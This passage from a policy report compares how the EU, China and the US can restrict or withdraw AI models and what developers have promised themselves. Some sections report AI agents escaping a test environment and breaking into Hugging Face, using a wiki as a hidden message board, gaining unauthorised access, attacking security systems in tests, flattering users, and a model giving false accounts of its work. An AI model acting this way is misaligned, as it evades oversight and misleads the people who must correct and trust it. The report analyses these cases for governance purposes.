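X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Her argument is strong for the Grok account, which posted its images on X, but harder to apply to Grok's own app and website, which people can use without visiting X. If the Commission accepts that distinction, a company could avoid some of its duties by moving a risky feature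 to a separate app.

Vergnolle still described the investigation as undecided on 3 December. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law in late 2025, before the Grok images appeared. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the remedies the Commission accepted from X in July 2026 concerned that older case. The Commission rarely fines anyone under this law. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach since 2023 and fines against three companies. The Commission says that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services more than penalties.

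Meanwhile, EU legislators used the separate AI Act to ban AI tools for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from December 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that removing images "after the harm is done" is not nearly enough, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old one. The slow investigation supports her, but a ban on the tool, unlike rules for platforms, can also cover images that nobody posts.

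### Why a partial fix was enough

The governments had objected to one feature and the images it produced. X could restrict that feature while Grok kept answering questions, writing code and making other pictures, so complying did the company fairly little harm. A filter that blocks requests to undress real people will sometimes block an innocent request, such as a swimwear shop's edit of a model's photo, but few people depend on such edits for their work. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 was more disruptive for users because finding software flaws is an ordinary part of programming.

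The evidence was also public. Any official could see what the Grok account was posting, whereas the finding against Fable 5 was in a confidential report that the two sides interpreted differently. One change to the account could also address complaints from many countries.

This made it easy for governments to settle for too little. Once the public account stopped posting bikini pictures, the most obvious reason for a block was gone. Yet Grok's own app was still undressing real people in images after the 14 January change, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Keeping the images off X reduced the harm, since far fewer people see a picture made in private, but the user can still post it elsewhere or send it to the victim.

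### The free speech objection

Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom replied that it "is not a censor" because it judges whether platforms take appropriate steps against content that is illegal in the UK, and does not tell them which posts or accounts to remove. This is a good answer for an investigation that has not blocked anything, but it would be less convincing for a court order blocking all of X, including millions of lawful posts. The court would, however, have to find such an order proportionate.

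The objection is stronger against the national blocks in Asia. Indonesia cut off lawful conversations with Grok along with the illegal images, before any court had considered the matter. The ministry could reply that X had left the tool running for paying users and that only a block would get a quick response. The blocks were short and X made concessions, which supports this defence. But X announced its main limits while many governments were pressing it, so nobody can tell how much the blocks contributed.

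In the United States, xAI is challenging a Minnesota law that forbids companies to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban" on speech, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The law took effect on 1 August, but a court has since put it on hold.

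In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* says he found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also thought the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. On 2 October, a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it does not establish that the law violates the First Amendment.

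xAI told the appeals court that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against such images, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports. That weakens its claim to be losing valuable speech, since it says it does not want to produce these images anyway. Its better argument is that no filter is perfect, and a company facing large penalties for each failure may block many lawful pictures to be safe. About a third of the 350 or so public figures that AI Forensics identified in Grok's images were politicians, and some of those pictures may have been satire.

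X's rule of 14 January is broader than Minnesota's statute in one respect, because it covers bikinis and other revealing clothes as well as nudity. A private company is free to set such a rule for its own product. But X adopted it while several governments were threatening penalties or blocking Grok, so official pressure may have removed more lawful images than the statute would have.

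## Standing powers in the European Union and China

The European Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms, against X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission has also had enforcement powers over AI models since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Act lets it tell a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used this power. China has been able to suspend generative AI services under dedicated rules since August 2023, and also checks most public chatbots before release.

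### Systemic risk

The Commission's strongest powers concern "systemic risk", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through the many products that run on the model.

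The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to break their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a developer from these duties.

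### From a warning to a withdrawal

A case can begin with the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. Springlex adds that at least a simple majority of members must agree. The Commission can act without an alert and doesn't have to act on one.

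The European Commission's next step is usually to request information under *Article 91*, which lets it ask for the developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint outside experts to test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows access to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure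 and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how officials test its model.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act then lets the Commission "request" that the developer comply with its basic duties, implement measures to reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

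The law defines "withdraw" and "recall" for AI systems, such as finished products, but the definitions show roughly how the two differ. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also disables the product for people who already have it. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, because the developer supplies it again with every answer. For an open-weight model, the Commission could get the download page closed but could not effectively recall copies people have already downloaded.

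Under Article 93, the Commission can require risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission require a model's withdrawal on less evidence than it needs to require risk-reducing measures. A court would probably not accept that result, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and it would be hard to show that withdrawal was necessary before anyone had tested whether risk-reducing measures would be enough.

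Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A developer whose model has systemic risk can offer commitments during this dialogue, such as a new classifier. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter, and it can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks them. Anthropic made a similar bargain with Lutnick in June 2026, but an EU developer would get a formal decision that it could study and challenge.

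### The developer's rights

Model developers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety. A recital reproduced by Springlex provides for this, and Article 94 of the AI Act makes it binding. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to appeal. The developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

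The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, it can do so if the developer ignores an Article 93 measure, refuses access to a model or breaks the Act's other rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer before fining it. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the Commission's file.

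Developers can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU's courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. Suing does not automatically suspend a decision, though a judge can suspend it while the case continues. To challenge an Article 93 "request", a developer would have to show that it counts as a decision, which it very likely does, given the fine for refusing.

### The emergency route

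The procedural regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission act much faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning a finding that looks right on first examination.

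The Commission's power to order interim measures may not survive a legal challenge. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention such measures. The Commission created them in a regulation that Parliament and the member states had authorised it to write about evaluations and the procedure for fines. A developer could argue that stopping a product goes far beyond procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. The developer's argument seems a little stronger, since Article 93 does not mention acting on a provisional finding, but no court has considered the question.

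### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so 24 August is almost certainly right.

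The AI Office sent two sets of letters headed "Simple request for information". In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese firms. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about some AI products, but Article 91 obliges model developers to answer.

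Much of the Commission's later activity concerned AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. During the summer, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported this incident but would not say when it had done so. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

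On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Cornelißen does not describe this as an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

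In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays its account that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. "Investigating" probably overstates how far the matter had gone. In November, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was "also possible", according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026).

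Virkkunen also disclosed that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. She admitted that officials had learned of some incidents from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

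Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That argument is easier to defend for a model that the company also sells in Europe. If the model were unreleased, the Commission would have no customer access to restrict and nothing to withdraw.

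By early December, the Commission had not announced an alert from the panel, a formal evaluation, an Article 93 measure or a fine. The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfake tools took effect on 2 December, but the requests the Commission sent to Google, Apple and Meta that day were under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Three non-profits had already urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to market removal. The Commission has so far relied on what companies tell it, though four months is a short time for a new regulator.

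### If the Fable 5 jailbreak had gone to Brussels

Suppose that in June 2027 Amazon finds a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 and takes it to the Commission instead of the White House. A year earlier, the Commission could not have enforced anything. If Amazon builds the model into its own products, the Act gives it the right to file a formal complaint about the developer. The AI Office could also act on an informal tip.

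| Step | What the Commission needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A stated purpose connected to compliance | Days if urgent; the first round took up to about seven weeks |
| Evaluation | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | Several weeks |
| Hearing the developer | Stated grounds for the planned measure | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Patch or other mitigation | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Days to decide, longer to build |
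| Restriction or withdrawal | Proof that it is necessary and appropriate | Days to decide |
| Emergency interim measure | Urgent risk and an apparent infringement | Days |

All of these times except the 10 working days are estimates. The figure for the first round comes from Arab 48's report of 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The ordinary route would probably take two to four months, whereas about a day passed between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would have time to train a new classifier before the Commission made a decision.

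The evidence would matter more than it did in Washington, because the Commission would have to connect the jailbreak to a risk specific to the most advanced models. Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could produce the same exploit code would therefore be a direct legal defence, whereas under the export rules it was mostly an argument about policy. But the Commission could test whether the technique reaches Fable 5's strongest abilities, and neither Anthropic nor the US government has published such a test. If it does, the comparison with weaker models would no longer help the company.

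Even then, the Commission would struggle to justify a withdrawal if a patch worked. The most likely result is a structured dialogue in which Anthropic offers its new classifier and the Commission makes the offer binding.

The emergency route would be faster, but the Commission would also need signs that Anthropic had tested carelessly or ignored a known weakness. Such signs would be hard to find because Fable 5 was tested so extensively. A jailbreak alone does not show that a developer broke the law, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, not to eliminate them. The Commission would have a much stronger case against a company that concealed the jailbreak after learning of it.

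The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including Anthropic, which is based in the United States. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could calculate a fine from Anthropic's worldwide turnover, but it could not order Anthropic to withdraw the model outside the EU. Italy's privacy orders have a similar territorial limit. Anthropic could comply with a withdrawal order by blocking users in the EU, as OpenAI did with users in Italy.

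The Commission would find it harder to enforce its demands against a developer with no European business. If a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a dangerous model and ignored the Commission, officials could fine it but might find no assets in Europe to collect from. Article 93 also covers only the developer, so it gives the Commission no direct power over a German company that runs its own copy.

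### China's checks before release

China regulates chatbots mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that only does research or uses a model internally.

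In China, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before release. This covers almost any public chatbot. The provider applies through the provincial office, which can test the model before the national regulator decides. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This "filing", as officials call it, works much like a licence, because a company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the filing is complete.

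A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk that the provider must test for, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from making the model refuse everything in order to pass.

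China's content tests mainly measure what a model writes, whereas the AI Act's category of systemic risk mainly concerns what the most capable models make possible. A weak model that criticises the Communist Party could fail in China but raise no systemic risk in Europe. A very capable model that can find serious software flaws might pass the Chinese tests, although generating attack code on request could still break other Chinese laws.

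### Correcting and suspending a service

A provider that discovers illegal content after release must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off anyone who uses the service for illegal activities.

The regulator can punish breaches under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, it can warn or publicly criticise the provider and set a deadline for correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can order it to suspend the service. The regulator can also have Chinese network companies block access to a foreign service that breaks the rules, which the AI Act does not let the Commission do.

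In 2024, the internet regulator of Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, used this power against a website called Kaishanhou AI Writing Master, which it found had generated prohibited information. The regulator gave the operator a formal warning, ordered it to improve its content checks, and suspended the AI writing function and updates to the site for 15 days. It announced the penalty and named the rules it had applied, but did not publish the offending text, so outsiders cannot judge whether 15 days was proportionate.

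Regulators also act against many products at once. In June 2025 the national regulator reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. These ranged from face-swapping tools to services that had skipped registration. With so many cases, regulators are unlikely to publish individual decisions for more than a few.

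### Humanlike services in 2026

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed separate rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. The draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. A service with more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have needed a security assessment.

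Shortly before the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents, which are chatbots whose character users can define. The regulator could not yet have punished either company under the new rules. A company that lets users create many characters may find it cheaper to remove them all than to check each one, especially if it expects strict enforcement. The two companies withdrew a lawful feature, and no regulator had to publish findings about any particular character or defend an order in court.

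### Speed, reasons and review

China can act faster than the EU once a service is public. A local office can suspend a feature without consulting a board or appointing experts, and China can block a foreign service without its owner's cooperation. The EU's ordinary route would take months, and its emergency route may not be lawful. But China's system is slower at the start, because a new chatbot has to pass its checks before anyone can use it, while a developer in the EU can release a model without asking permission.

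The European Commission must explain a measure to the company concerned, but it tells the public less. It has kept the recipients of its first requests secret and could redact much of a later decision to protect business secrets. Chinese law also requires officials to give the company the facts and legal grounds for a penalty, but their public notices are often only a few sentences long, so other developers have little idea where the limits are.

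The EU and China differ most in independent review. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, which regularly annul the Commission's decisions and can suspend them in urgent cases. A Chinese company can sue the regulator or ask a higher authority to reconsider a penalty, but the courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, and a company that needs the same regulator's approval for its next model has little reason to sue. OpenAI had a similar incentive to cooperate with the White House over GPT-5.6. European developers may also be reluctant to sue, but they would risk less because the Commission does not approve their models before release.

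## What developers have promised to do themselves

Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the developer usually decides alone whether to release it. Since 2023 the largest developers have publicly promised to take certain precautions. Most of these promises concern models that are not yet public, and few commit a company to withdrawing a model that people already use.

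| Promise | Withdraw a released model? | Hold back an unreleased one? | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | No, only test it first | Receives information |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Not expressly | Yes, if the company cannot keep severe risks below its own thresholds | Input on the thresholds |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Not expressly, though new evidence can reopen an assessment | Yes, until safeguards are good enough | None in the decision |
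| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Not expressly, though safeguards stay under review | Yes, until an internal body approves | May hear about serious risks |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | An earlier version did | Only while Anthropic has a significant lead | None in the decision |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, but companies must fix problems | No | None in the decision |

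### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits the companies to testing major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to publishing reports on the results. It does not set out what a company should do if a test goes badly. It also doesn't specify who will audit the companies or hold them to account (Fortune, 2023).

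The companies also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about "attempts to circumvent safeguards". Amazon did roughly this with the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026. But the commitments contain no procedure to follow after such a report.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a stronger promise to the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Zhipu AI from China and Mistral from France as well as the main American developers. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the central promise, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to consult governments,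 among others, when setting the thresholds, but the companies themselves decide whether a model exceeds them.

The Seoul text could also be read as a promise to withdraw models. A developer is still deploying a hosted model as long as the model answers requests, so a company that found an intolerable risk after release would arguably have to stop offering it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the text as a commitment by companies "to halt their models". But the signatories did not mention withdrawal, and a company could argue that it had promised only to be careful before release.

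Developers have also been slow to keep promises to governments. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let officials test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access has since become more common. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic promised expanded access in June. These arrangements help officials find problems early but give them no veto.

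### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's most dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for one rated Critical it also requires safeguards during development. According to The Decoder, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, management makes the final decision, and OpenAI can reopen an assessment if it gets new data. The promise sets a condition for releasing a model, although a reopened assessment could lead OpenAI to withdraw one.

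OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises to check first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor.

In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An unnamed safety researcher defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and that terms of service can deal with it.

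In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework just as its models were reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the document dated from 2023, so OpenAI had good reasons to revise it, but the timing shows how easily a company can change its own test. The existing framework did slow OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release and paused some training for two weeks. In the same post, OpenAI rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient under a standard the company had written itself.

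Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for its models. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company will put it on general release only after an internal body approves a "safety case", a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. It also warns that its precautions will achieve much less if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

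Anthropic made the clearest promise to withdraw a model, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a released model crossed a capability threshold and Anthropic could not contain the risk, even with temporary measures, it would "de-deploy" the model and offer a less capable one until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic would not have had to ask a government first, and a government could not have invoked the clause.

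### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with a promise to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead over other developers. It also promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals.

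Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by a careful developer may make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

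Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, replied in the same article that without fixed triggers, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant, and it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, when developers have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for training, where a developer that pauses for long could fall behind its leading competitors. It is much weaker for withdrawing a released model. A company that takes a model offline for a few weeks to repair its safeguards loses revenue and annoys customers, but it can continue its research. Anthropic could therefore have given up its promise to pause training and still kept a firm promise to withdraw a released model.

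### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four requirements:

- internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking other systems
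- an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

A patch, a rollback or a complete withdrawal could each count as a fix, and the company chooses which to use. The accord is weaker than the Seoul text in that it does not commit anyone to holding back a dangerous model, but its oversight provisions are stronger because they involve outsiders and make directors responsible.

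The government signed the accord but gave itself no part in these checks. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how fast a developer can act when it wants to. The update had made the model too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it without any government involvement. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and users complained over the weekend. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

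OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. It admitted on 2 May that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model because automated evaluations and user trials looked good. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

The rollback had little to do with OpenAI's formal promises, because the framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not excessive flattery. OpenAI acted because the product was bad and a better version was available. That is encouraging for visible faults, which users will complain about, but users have less reason to complain if they discover that a model will help them break into computers.

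### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's own researchers found safety problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch after the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it also tried to use outside tools when this was risky, although it gave up less easily on hard tasks.

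On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The reports do not give the date of the failed tests, so outsiders cannot tell how long the decision took.

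None of the reports mentions a government request. But OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it had just stopped some training because of another incident. Even without a demand from officials, the company would have known that a release might bring more trouble.

Shelving the model was a sacrifice, but probably a small one. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The delay evidently hadn't left OpenAI far behind, since it claimed that the new version beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

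After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard hacking exercises would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI published this result without announcing any withdrawal of Sol. It said the tests had run without the public version's safeguards, which it believed would have prevented the break-in. That is a fair reason to keep a model on sale, but it depends on OpenAI's own assessment of its safeguards.

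### California's SB 53

California has gone furthest in making developers' promises legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

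Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size, but cannot order a withdrawal. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as High for cyber risk. The group said the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself for models at that level, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously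 over long periods.

OpenAI may well have meant that, but outsiders could only go by what it had published. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law. SB 53 may give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a company is easier to penalise for breaking a precise promise than a vague one. No public record shows a regulator or court penalising a developer for breaking any of the promises described here.

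### Other ways to enforce a promise

Consumer protection law could cover some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses this idea. The Commission would have an easier case against a company that never hired the auditor it had promised than against one whose controls were not "robust", a term the accord does not define. The Cato Institute also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials might punish a breach with an export ban instead of a fine. Lutnick has already reserved the option of an export ban against Anthropic, which would lose far more from a ban than from SB 53's $1 million penalty.

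Developers can make more specific commitments by contract. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. As part of the deal, it agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could require precautions, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own thresholds allowed the release. OpenAI cannot drop this arrangement as easily as it can rewrite its framework. However, the committee's power to halt a release is much clearer than any power to withdraw a model months later.

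Outside auditors can find breaches of a developer's promises but cannot punish them. Under the September accord, the company chooses its auditor, who reports to the board committee and cannot stop a release. The Cato Institute prefers this arrangement to government licensing because it is more flexible, and adds that audit records could later help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. But auditors may hesitate to criticise a developer they depend on for fees. A requirement to publish their main findings would make the audits more useful to everyone else.

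### Restraint and competition

Companies can reasonably claim that they can often do this job better than a government. They see the test results first, know which repairs are possible, and can restore an old version in a day. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o and shelved GPT-6.1 without the confusion that surrounded the June order against Anthropic. A government that waits for the developer to act also avoids cutting off users over a problem it has misunderstood.

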